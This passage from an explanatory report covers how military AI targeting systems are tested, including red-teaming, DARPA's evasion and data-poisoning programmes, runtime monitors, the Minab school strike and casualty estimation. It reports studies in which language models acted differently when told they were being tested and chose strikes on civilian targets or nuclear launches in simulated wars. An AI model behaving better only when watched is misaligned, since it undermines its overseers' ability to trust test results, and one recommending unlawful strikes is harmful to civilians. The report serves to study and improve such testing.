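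Tests on a range are closer to the conditions of a strike. They use real sensors, vehicles and weather, and the testers know exactly what they have put on the range. These tests require aircraft, crews and long waits for the right weather. On a desert range, testers also have to bring in or build the civilian objects that the software is likely to confuse with targets.

Simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers, but they measure the software's failure rate in the simulator, so they can't simply be added to the count of range trials. Running more of them measures that rate more precisely but can't reveal a kind of failure that the simulator doesn't reproduce. Suppose the software passes 300 range trials and 10,000 simulated ones without a failure. Treating these as 10,300 range trials would put the failure rate below 0.03 percent, but the true rate could be higher because of failures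 missing from the simulator.

Testers can measure the gap between simulation and reality by rebuilding each range trial in the simulator and comparing the results. If they do this for all 300 trials and find no disagreement, then by the same formula the software could still pass in simulation but fail in reality in up to 1 percent of cases. The real failure rate can't exceed the simulated rate plus this rate of disagreement, so the bound is again about 1 percent. Simulation is still very useful for finding failures, because one bad result in 10,000 simulated runs shows testers what to try on the range.

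### Attacks by a separate team

None of these trials includes an opponent. A *red team*, separate from the developers, can fill that role by playing the enemy and trying to make the system fail. The main choice is how much to tell the team about the system. A team with full access to the model finds weaknesses faster, but one with little access imitates most enemies better. If a team with little access finds nothing, it may simply have run out of time.

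Estimating how often strikes would fail from a red team's success rate also requires knowing how often a real enemy would attempt deception and how capable that enemy is. If the red team succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, and the enemy tried in one strike out of ten and succeeded as often, deception would make 3 percent of strikes fail. That is three times the rate that 300 failure-free trials without an opponent had ruled out.

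DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has run two programmes on the subject. According to the programme page for the first, *GARD* (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), attacks on machine learning need less and less knowledge of the system and still work well against defences. GARD's test tools include Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and see whether the result repeats (DARPA, 2021). Armory draws on a software library that covers, among other threats, *evasion* (misleading a finished model through its input) and *poisoning* (tampering with the data a model learns from). DARPA later passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's digital and AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

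The second programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to build a red team for systems already in the field. DARPA says researchers usually test these attacks in much more controlled settings than a battlefield and have not shown that they work in operations. The danger could therefore be smaller than laboratory results suggest, but DARPA concludes that the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". According to DARPA, the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said nobody has a well-developed capability to assess deployed battlefield AI for such weaknesses.

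SABER's published plans address both difficulties above. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the red team will receive differing amounts of information so that the programme can measure how much access matters. The team will also have to consider effects on several sensors, since the ground vehicle under test has colour cameras and a laser scanner, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. This is a fairer test than fooling one camera. The work is still at an early stage. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February. So far the two programmes have published tools and plans, but no failure rate for any targeting system in service.

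### Monitoring and retesting

The software will be used in some conditions that nobody tested, however thorough the tests were. A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that runs while the software is in use and raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the test data. The simplest version compares the weather report, sensor angle and location with a list of permitted conditions. A more complex version compares the model's internal values for a new image with its values for the test images, and raises the alarm if they differ too much.

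The monitor's threshold determines how many unfamiliar cases it misses and how many alarms staff must check. Suppose the software makes 1,000 nominations a day, 50 of them in unfamiliar conditions. A monitor that catches 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest raises about 88 alarms and misses 10 unfamiliar cases. A more sensitive setting might catch 95 percent and wrongly flag 20 percent. It would miss only two or three cases but raise about 238 alarms. If each alarm takes seven minutes to check, the first setting requires about 10 hours of staff time a day and the second about 28. Staff under pressure may turn the sensitivity down.

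This kind of monitor raises no alarm for a good decoy or a school in a former barracks, because both look like real targets and so resemble the test data. Monitoring is also of little use unless the force has decided what to do after an alarm. The Department of Defense guidebook includes a design for *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor can switch control to a simpler and better-understood system. For a nomination, the natural fallback is an analyst who starts from the original images without seeing the software's label.

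After every change to the software, testers have to decide how much to test again. Nobody can repeat 3,000 range trials after overnight retraining like that done by Maven's engineers for snow in Ukraine. A computer can, however, run the new version on a library of recorded trials in a few hours and list every case where its result differs from the old version's. That list matters more than the new average, because a version that fixes 60 errors and introduces 40 scores higher, even though the new errors may include clinics mistaken for targets. The library becomes less useful over time because engineers who repeatedly see the same results will tune the model to them, so testers need to keep part of it secret and add new images. They also need to agree in advance which changes are big enough to require new range trials.

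Published guidance is moving towards this kind of continuous testing. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, prepared for the Pentagon's developmental test office, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) argue that the Department of Defense should stop treating testing as a single event and make it a process that begins at the start of the system's life cycle. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing, which come later, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing of autonomous systems. These documents describe how to test, so they don't show how well any particular targeting system performed.

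### Why language models need separate tests

The February 2025 guidebook largely leaves generative AI to future editions. That is a considerable gap, because Maven has included Claude, a language model. A language model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets can make mistakes because of how someone phrased a request, give different answers to the same request, or present as fact something that is in none of its sources.

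*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) measured how much models' advice changes when the same request is repeated or reworded. The researchers asked five models for advice in an invented crisis over Taiwan, collected 20 answers at a time, and scored how much the answers differed in meaning. Identical answers score 0. Swapping words for synonyms scored about 0.08, and the researchers took 0.25 as a sign of some real difference in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed in substance. Turning off the random variation didn't solve the problem, because rewording the request without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than chance did. Those models are old now, but testers can still use the method of asking the same question many times and in many ways, and counting how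 often the recommendation changes.

Newer models can still be very sensitive to wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 percent of runs with an English prompt and 17 percent with a Japanese one. In a version where its side was already winning, telling it to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Each figure comes from 30 runs of a board game, which is a very different task from choosing an aimpoint. But a change that a user might think harmless more than doubled the launch rate, so testers need to try the exact instructions that the force will use.

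A model may also behave better because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that this was a test of the model's alignment with human values. This sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and willingness fell in every model. The models gave less weight to the chance of winning, but there was only weak evidence that they gave more weight to civilian deaths. The study shows that the label "test" changed the models' answers, but it doesn't show that they were hiding anything. Testers can reduce the problem by mixing test cases into ordinary work, so that nothing in the prompt identifies them as tests.

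Repeating the question exposes invented facts only if the model invents something different each time, so testers have to compare each statement with the documents in the target's folder. Even if each statement has a 99 percent chance of being supported, about 18 percent of summaries with 20 factual statements will contain at least one that isn't.

### Tests of strike choices and the law

A model may answer questions about the law of war correctly and still recommend unlawful strikes. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American rules on the law of war, the use of force and military ethics. The best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, got 95.4 percent right. Each question had only three possible answers, and none required the model to identify a legal problem unprompted.

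In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested the choices that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 made in 90 simulated air wars, 30 for each model. Each war lasted 14 turns, and one model ran all six nations, each of which could choose up to three actions per turn. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on *dual-use* targets (those that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as power stations and ports), and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

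| Model | Wars with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per war | Dual-use strikes per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

GPT-4o, one of the two best models on the legal questions, attacked civilian targets in about a third of its wars. These strikes were clustered, with all three models averaging about five in each war that had any. The models therefore differed mainly in how many of their wars included civilian strikes, and much less in the number of strikes in each of those wars. Because of this clustering, the sample size is 30 wars per model, even though each war contained up to 252 choices. Gemini attacked civilian targets in 5 of its 30 wars, so the true share of its wars with such strikes could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent.

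Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three historical attacks of the same type. The average rose from 16.5 per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with only one decision would miss that rise. But the casualty figures are rough, as he acknowledges, and are useful only for comparing models. He also concedes that making half the listed options strikes may have encouraged aggression. There was no human comparison group, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better in the same game. They also don't predict how a model adapted for military use would behave.

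*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor with newer models. It asked nine models for a plan of action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Military lawyers prepared checklists for judging whether each plan was legal. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in only 31.0 to 38.5 percent, and often approved direct strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Five of the nine models could reason before answering, and asking them to do so raised their compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average.

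Differences of three or four points between the leading models could come from the judging. Three of the tested models also acted as judges, and in a check on 27 scenarios they agreed with human experts between 85 and 93 percent of the time. According to the paper, the tests took place in January and February 2026, before the public release of GPT-5.4 Pro.

The results on incomplete intelligence are more useful for a commander, because the drops in score are too large for small judging errors to explain. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the military quality of its plans when it had all the information, 0.74 with 40 percent of the information missing, and 0.52 with 60 percent missing. Contradictory reports lowered the score more than missing information did. When they replaced 40 percent of the information, the model scored 0.48. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the conflict,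 or to fall back on counting troops, even though they could have asked for more information. A test of a language model for targeting therefore has to include missing information and conflicting reports.

Li and colleagues also compressed the three small models, storing their internal numbers less precisely so they use less memory and run faster on a field computer. Legal compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent in one model and from 38.5 to 14.5 percent in another. A force that tested the full version of a model and then compressed it for field use would have to test it again.

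## Estimating who is near the target and what harm would follow

A correctly identified depot can still have a family living next door. The invented depot strike put the expected harm to those neighbours at one casualty. Staff arrive at such a figure by estimating how many people will be in each nearby building, multiplying by the chance that the weapon kills or injures each of them, and adding up the results:

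expected casualties nearby = Σ *n*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of people in building *i* and *h*ᵢ is each person's chance of death or injury. If four people are at home and each has a one-in-four chance, the expected number of casualties is one. Engineers have measured explosions for decades, so staff usually have a firmer basis for estimating *h* than *n*. Their estimate of *n* can be wrong by hundreds if none of them knows that a building is a school.

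### Five sources for the number of people

| Source | What it measures | How long it stays useful | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike list (a register of protected places, such as hospitals and schools) | Location and type of each registered place | Until the place opens, closes or moves | People in ordinary homes and in unregistered schools, clinics or shelters |
| Population tables and maps | Average number of people in a type of building or a map square | Years in peacetime, days once people flee | Displaced families, visitors and crowds |
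| Observation of daily routines | People whom a drone or other sensor sees coming and going | Days, or hours once fighting starts | People who stay indoors or come at unusual times |
| Phone location data | Active phones in an area | Minutes to hours | Small children, and anyone without a phone, power or signal |
| Recent imagery | Buildings, vehicles and people in the open at one moment | Minutes for people, months for buildings | Everyone under a roof |

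A no-strike list contains no headcount. A blank area on it may have no protected buildings, or nobody may have registered them.

Population figures are averages, which can mislead badly for a place that is either full or empty. LandScan Global, a map from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimates the average number of people over 24 hours in squares about a kilometre across. The school in Minab had 403 pupils, according to *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (ABC Color, 2026), a report by the Spanish news agency EFE. If it was open 30 hours a week, it held an average of 72 children over the whole week, although it would have been nearly full during school hours and nearly empty the rest of the time. Tables that separate school hours from evenings are more accurate if they use the local calendar. The strike came on a Saturday, when schools in many countries are closed,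 so a table based on another country's calendar could have counted the school as empty.

Neither a no-strike list nor a population table shows passers-by, so staff depend on observation to find them. Suppose a drone watches the road beside a target from two to four in the morning for three nights, and nobody passes. By the calculation testers use for failure-free trials, the chance of somebody passing on a given night could still be as high as 63 percent. Ten empty nights would lower that limit to 26 percent, but few commanders can spare a drone for that long. The crew may also be watching the wrong thing, as when American operators followed a car for about eight hours before mistakenly striking it in Kabul in August 2021.

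Imagery has a similar weakness, because even an hour-old photograph shows only the people who were outdoors. Parked cars and laundry suggest that someone lives in a house, but they don't show how many people do.

### Israel's phone-based estimates in Gaza

Phone data is the freshest of these sources, but an analyst has to convert phones into people:

people present = active phones / share of people with an active phone

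The New York Times reported in October 2023 that the Israeli army was tracking more than a million phones to see how far northern Gaza had emptied. According to +972 Magazine's report on Lavender, the army used such evacuation estimates to calculate how many people were in each house. Software took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the district's population thought to have left. If that share was half, a house with ten residents counted as having five. An officer told the magazine that the army had checked such estimates in earlier operations by watching the houses, but did not do so in this war, to save time. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that estimates often relied on phone use across a wider neighbourhood. These accounts come largely from anonymous officers. The army has said that human analysts make the final decision and comply with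 the law. It has not published a comparison of its estimates with the number of people who were in the buildings.

Power cuts can make a district look emptier than it is to software that estimates population from active phones. Suppose a district had 10,000 residents and 4,500 active phones before the war, and a week later 1,800 phones are active. If the share of residents with an active phone is unchanged, 4,000 people remain. If flat batteries have halved that share, 8,000 remain. Software that assumed an unchanged share would then count four people in a house where ten lived before the war, when the true average for such houses is eight.

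Even an accurate count of the people left in a district wouldn't show how many are in one house. If 40 percent of the residents stayed, each ten-person house might hold four people, or most houses might be empty while relatives crowd thirty to a room elsewhere. The district average is also probably too low for the houses the army chose to strike. According to +972, the army often struck suspects after tracking them to their family homes, and a man who still sleeps at home probably has a family that has stayed too.

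### Software that searches for civilians

Palantir's engineers described its Collateral Concern Check tool in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* The operator picks a radius around the proposed target and the data sets to search, and the software lists any schools, hospitals or housing it finds there. Every search includes the global no-strike list. Commanders can add other data and require several checks during the targeting process.

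This is useful clerical work, and software is less likely than a tired analyst to miss an entry. But an empty result means only that the chosen data contained nothing within the chosen radius. Palantir wants to add more recent sources, such as phone locations, social media posts and reports from aid workers, which are often in documents or videos that staff have no time to review. Another of its products, Target Workbench, has optional AI that detects civilians, including people just passing through. The user confirms or rejects each detection before it enters the collateral check.

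Lewis and Ilachinski had proposed similar functions earlier, in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), drawing on several thousand incidents that their research organisation, CNA, had analysed. They suggested an alert when someone walks into the area around a target, because crews tend to fixate on the target. They also suggested comparing the imagery behind the collateral estimate with newer pictures, so that extra vehicles beside a house would prompt a second look. They proposed two other alerts, one to warn a crew that it had lost its target in traffic and was now following a civilian car, and one for protected symbols such as the red cross.

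There is very little public evidence that any of this works. Palantir demonstrated Target Workbench in June 2025, but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports no measured results. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments that showed recognising protected symbols is useful, but they give no detection rate. To test the software properly, testers would place known numbers of people in and around buildings, then count how many it found and how many false alerts it raised. They would have to report results for people indoors separately, because a camera that finds everyone in a courtyard may miss everyone inside the building.

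David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that these tools would matter in a war with China. He told the magazine there could be thousands of targets a day, and that the most valuable would be commanders in deep bunkers with no civilians around them. A Pentagon official disagreed, arguing that speed raises the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could send weapons off course. The official's argument is more convincing, because Deptula also expects strikes on infrastructure that civilians depend on, and one of the American targets on the first day in Iran was a school.

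### The school in Minab

Satellite images described in the Los Angeles Times show that by 2017 the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab had its own entrances and a wall separating it from the Revolutionary Guard's naval compound. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool wasn't linked to the database the armed forces use to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of newspaper reports. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government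 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That would date it to about 2019, after the walls and the pitch had appeared. If that is right, the existing imagery already showed that the site had changed, but staff needed a reason to question the use listed in the database. An alert of the kind Lewis and Ilachinski proposed might also have missed the error, because the images from 2019 and 2026 would both have shown a school.

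Other reviewers could have raised the question. It is unclear whether Central Command, which carried out the strike, asked intelligence agencies to vet the target. No one from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site, although such reviews had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90 percent, leaving Central Command with one person instead of ten. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it is uncertain whether a review would have caught the mistake.

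Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds while children were in class. Iran's ambassador in Geneva at first said that 150 students had died, which Reuters could not confirm (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Other Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180 dead. The journalist Banafsheh Zand objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that the figures came only from the regime, and asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. ABC Color's later breakdown lists 73 boys and 47 girls among 156 dead, so boys evidently attended. The best-documented count comes from the research group Airwars, which identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children (quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026). Iran's mission to the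 UN still gave 168 in a statement carried by Tehran Times' *Iran urges world to remember children killed in Minab school strikes*.

The fullest official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission called the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report* for Antiwar.com, wrote that the mission also rejected the explanation that missiles aimed at the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The mission said US forces had relied on intelligence about a senior commander's presence without adequately verifying it, and had acted recklessly.

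American officials gave the Los Angeles Times a somewhat different account, describing an outdated entry for the building. Both accounts could be true, but they call for different remedies. A corrected database would have shown a school, while a report about a commander's whereabouts needs checking on the day of the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions.

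The Pentagon's own report could settle much of this. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Admiral Cooper acknowledged in May that his inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But officials intended to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to sources cited in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (The Straits Times). On 27 November, ABC Color wrote that the findings were still unpublished.

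People who know the inquiry disagree about how much AI was to blame. Officials involved in it said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale information, though it's unclear why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

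The public evidence suggests that the original mistake was an uncorrected entry. Planners working from a paper list could have made the same mistake, but Maven probably made the error easier to miss by speeding up the work and giving some staff the impression that a check had taken place. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

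### From the explosion to the casualties

Once staff know who is nearby, they can estimate what the weapon would do to them. Blast weakens quickly with distance. Two charges of the same explosive produce the same peak pressure at the same *scaled distance*:

*Z* = *R* / *W*^(1/3)

*R* is the distance from the explosion and *W* the weight of explosive. Eight times as much explosive therefore produces a given pressure at twice the distance. Engineers use tables to convert *Z* into pressure, and pressure into the likelihood of broken windows, burst eardrums or collapsed walls.

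The risk from fragments is calculated differently, from the number expected to hit a person. Suppose a bomb's casing breaks into 5,000 dangerous pieces that fly evenly in all directions, and a standing person exposes half a square metre of body area. At 20 metres the expected number of hits is 5,000 × 0.5 / (4π × 20²), or about 0.5, which gives a 39 percent chance of at least one hit. At 40 metres the chance is 12 percent. Real fragments slow down and spread unevenly, so planners need fragment patterns measured in test detonations.

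Indoors, walls stop many fragments but may fall on the people behind them. A *fragility curve* gives the probability that a type of building collapses at a given pressure. Suppose the neighbours' house has a 20 percent chance of collapse. The strike would kill or injure 85 percent of the people inside if the house collapses and 10 percent if it stays up. Each person's risk is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.10, or 25 percent, which gives the one expected casualty among four people. If the house is of weaker brick and has a 50 percent chance of collapse, the estimate rises to 1.9. A photograph from above may not show which kind of house it is. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which works to reduce civilian casualties, suggested to Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help account for local building materials and terrain.

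Engineers can check blast and collapse models against instrumented test walls, and accidental explosions and terrorist bombings provide data on injuries. These checks apply less well to a narrow street that channels the blast, or to a house that earlier strikes have cracked. If the target is an ammunition depot, its contents may also explode. Five tonnes of stored explosive would produce a given blast pressure almost four times as far away as a bomb containing 90 kilograms. This second explosion can cause most of the harm, but it is nearly impossible to estimate because staff rarely know how much explosive is inside or whether all of it will go off.

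### When a strike cuts power and water

*Reverberating effects* are the harm that follows from damage to services such as water, power and hospitals. Suppose the bomb also disables an unstaffed electrical substation across the road from the depot. The substation supplies the town's water pumps and its hospital, but an estimate of immediate casualties would leave out any harm caused by their loss of power.

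| Hours after the strike | What happens if nobody restores power |
|---|---|
| 0 | The pumps stop and the hospital starts its generator |
| 12 | The town's water tower runs dry |
| 36 | The hospital's own tank runs dry, so staff cannot provide dialysis or clean instruments properly |
| 48 | The generator runs out of fuel |

If engineers restore power after ten hours, neither the town nor the hospital runs out of water. If they need 72 hours, the hospital spends 36 hours without water and 24 without electricity. The harm from the same physical damage therefore depends on spare parts, fuel deliveries and whether repair crews can reach the site safely.

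A detailed model treats each facility as a point in a network, linked to the supplies it needs, and records how long its reserves last. A computer then works forward hour by hour, as in the table. The calculation is easy once staff have the inputs, but those are hard to get. Staff can trace power lines on satellite images, but they can't see how much diesel is in the hospital's tank, and the enemy's utility company is unlikely to share its data.

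A coarser method needs less detail. The *inoperability input-output model*, which Yacov Haimes and Pu Jiang introduced in 2001, adapts an economist's table of how industries supply one another:

loss of service *i* = direct damage to *i* + Σ (dependence of *i* on *j*) × (loss of service *j*)

If the strike removes half the town's power, and water depends on power with a weight of 0.8, the town loses 40 percent of its water. If the hospital depends on power with a weight of 0.3 and on water with a weight of 0.5, it loses 0.3 × 50 + 0.5 × 40, or 35 percent of its capacity. The model helps identify which services depend most on the substation. It handles reserves badly, because a hospital with a working generator loses very little capacity until the fuel runs out, and then loses almost all of it at once.

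To estimate deaths, staff would also need to know how many people turn to dirty water, how many of them fall ill, and how many of the sick can't get treatment. If each of the three numbers could be off by a factor of two, the estimated death toll could be off by a factor of eight.

Researchers can check a model's prediction of how an outage spreads against recorded blackouts and storms, but they have much less data for checking its predicted deaths. After Hurricane Maria cut power across Puerto Rico in 2017, the official toll stood at 64 until a George Washington University study estimated 2,975 excess deaths. In Iraq, Alberto Ascherio and colleagues estimated in 1992 that the Gulf War and trade sanctions had caused more than 46,900 child deaths in the first eight months of 1991. Bombing had wrecked the power system that ran Iraq's water and sewage plants, but the estimate can't separate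 the effects of that damage from those of the sanctions and the uprisings that followed. Researchers could hardly use such data to validate a model's predicted deaths from a strike on one substation.

### How far ahead staff can forecast

Before a strike, staff can forecast fairly well how far a weapon's blast will reach, which buildings lie within that distance and which services would immediately lose power. They can estimate a range for the number of people inside if someone has recently checked what the buildings are used for. Longer-term harm is better expressed as conditions, such as "the hospital loses water if repairs take more than 36 hours", so that a commander knows what to find out and what aid to prepare.

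The movements of individual people are much harder to forecast. In the 30 seconds a bomb might take to fall, a pedestrian can walk about 40 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour can cover more than 400. A cruise missile may fly for an hour. An alert about a passer-by helps only if a camera is watching the target while the operator can still divert the weapon.

A first strike can also change who is near the target when a second one hits. Accounts of Minab differ on the time between the explosions. Fox News mentions reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert consulted by Stewart and Ali thought the school and compound were hit simultaneously or nearly so. ABC Color counts nine parents among the dead. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, some of those parents may have come because of the first explosion, and a headcount made before the attack would not have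 included them.

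## Combining the estimates in a simulation of the whole strike

Many quantities in a strike depend on one another. For example, parents may have rushed to the school in Minab after the first explosion, which would have increased the number of people there. A building's actual use also affects how many people are inside, and the time of day affects both that number and how clearly a camera shows the target. Staff who estimate each quantity separately and then multiply the averages ignore these connections.

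A *Monte Carlo simulation* can keep them. The program simulates the same strike thousands of times, drawing a random value for each uncertain quantity, and counts how often each outcome occurs. Weaponeering software already predicts damage to a target this way. Extending the method to the whole strike, including the chance that the target is wrong, takes little new mathematics, but finding good input values is hard.

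### One run of the simulation

Take a building that software has flagged as an ammunition depot. Each run goes through these steps:

1. Draw what the building really is. In most runs it is a depot. In the rest, the program picks an alternative, such as a workshop, a home or a school, according to how likely each one is.
2. Draw the time of impact, allowing for delays.
3. Draw whether the weapon works and where it lands, using the combined error of target location and weapon delivery.
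4. Draw the number of people in each building and on the street, given the results of steps 1 and 2.
5. If the building is a depot, draw whether its contents explode.
6. Work out each person's chance of dying from the blast, fragments and collapsing walls, then draw who dies.
7. Record the civilian deaths, whether the strike destroyed a lawful target, and which services it cut off.

After 10,000 runs, the program sorts the results and reports how often each one occurred. The order of the steps matters because the headcount in step 4 depends on the result of step 1. If step 4 used the headcount for a military store regardless of that result, the program would count only a handful of guards even when the building was a school.

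### From an average to a range of outcomes

Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the building is a depot. If it is, staff expect 0.2 civilian deaths in the house next door. If it isn't, they expect 6 deaths.

expected civilian deaths = 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.19 + 0.30 = 0.49

That is more than double the 0.2 that staff would report if they took the identification for granted. But no strike kills 0.49 people, and the average hides what could actually happen. Let the 0.2 stand for a one-in-ten chance that two neighbours die, and the 6 for a workshop that is empty half the time and otherwise loses twelve people. The simulation then gives roughly these results:

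| Civilian deaths | Runs out of 10,000 | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,800 | none |
| 2 | 950 | 39% |
| 12 | 250 | 61% |

Most of the expected deaths come from an outcome that occurs in one run in forty. A simulation of only 100 runs has an 8 percent chance of missing it. With 10,000 runs, the average number of deaths is within about 0.04 of the model's expected value, though the model itself may be wrong.

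The simulation can also include a link between the software's errors and whether the workshop is occupied, which the formula for the average leaves out. Lorries loading at a busy workshop may look like lorries loading at a depot, so the software may be more likely to mistake the workshop for a depot when people are inside. If the workshop is occupied in 80 percent of the mistaken cases instead of half, expected deaths rise from 0.49 to 0.67, even though the error rate is unchanged.

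*Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020) describes how one estimate led President Trump to call off a strike on Iran in June 2019. He had been told that the strike would kill 150 people. Thorne, an Air Force officer writing at the US Naval War College, thinks Trump took the estimate for a certainty, though this is speculation. Press reports cited by Thorne say the figure was based on the number of people at the sites during the day, although the strike would have taken place at night. A simulation with the planned hour in step 2 would have used the night-time headcount.

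### Which input changes the answer most

Doubling the error rate to 10 percent raises the expected deaths to 0.78. Doubling the deaths at a wrong target gives 0.79, and doubling the deaths next door to a real depot gives 0.68. The inputs look about equally important when each is doubled, but staff know some of them more precisely than others, so it makes more sense to vary each one over the range that the evidence allows.

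| Input | Range tried | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the target is wrong | 1% to 20% | 0.26 to 1.36 |
| Deaths if it is wrong | 3 to 12 | 0.34 to 0.79 |
| Deaths if it is right | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.40 to 0.68 |

The identification error matters most here because its range is wide. An upper limit of 20 percent is not excessive, since published error rates for military targeting software range from about 10 percent to more than 50 percent. Each extra percentage point of error adds as many expected deaths as a 30 percent increase in the estimate for the neighbours.

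The error rate would matter much less in a crowded street. If a strike on a real depot would kill five neighbours and a strike on a workshop would kill six people, doubling the error rate from 5% to 10% would raise expected civilian deaths only from 5.05 to 5.10. Identification therefore dominates the civilian estimate when the surroundings are nearly empty, and those strikes look safest under a method that assumes the target is right.

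### A thousand strikes with a shared fault

Over 1,000 strikes with a 5 percent error rate, the expected number of wrong targets is 50. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7

so the campaign would probably hit between about 36 and 64 wrong targets. Independence is a generous assumption, however. The same model may nominate every target, the same old database may supply the building types, and one faulty update can affect a whole night's work.

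Now suppose that a shared fault is as likely to be present as not. With the fault the error rate is 9 percent, and without it 1 percent. The average is still 50 wrong targets, but the campaign will end up near 10 or near 90, both of which are 40 away from the average. Adding the ordinary random variation within each case, which has an average variance of 45.9, gives

√(45.9 + 40²) ≈ 41

Expected civilian deaths over the campaign are 490 in both versions. With independent errors, the total would usually fall within about 120 of that. With the possible fault, it would be around 260 or around 720. The spread is six times as large in the version with the possible fault as in the one with independent errors, although the correlation between the errors in any two strikes is only about 0.03.

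A commander who approves strikes one at a time can't see this difference, because each strike still has an expected toll of 0.49. As the number of strikes grows, independent errors become more predictable as a share of the total, but the danger from a shared fault doesn't average out, because the fault affects every strike equally.

Staff can check for such a fault before they start by having analysts recheck 100 nominations. The analysts need evidence that the software didn't use. They should find about one error if there is no fault and about nine if there is. If staff treat four or more errors as a sign of the fault, they would be right about 98 times in 100.

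### What is unknown rather than random

Whether anyone is in the workshop when the bomb lands varies from one strike to the next, but the software's error rate under given conditions is fixed, and staff do not know it. If the program draws a new error rate for every run, it mixes these two kinds of uncertainty and returns an expected toll of 0.49, which does not show that the true expected toll is either 0.26 or 0.72.

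The usual remedy is a simulation with two loops. The outer loop picks a value for each unknown quantity, such as the error rate, and holds it fixed while the inner loop simulates 10,000 strikes. The program repeats this for, say, 100 sets of values. Staff can then report that expected deaths lie between 0.26 and 0.72, depending on the unknown error rate. More testing might narrow that range, but running the simulation more times won't.

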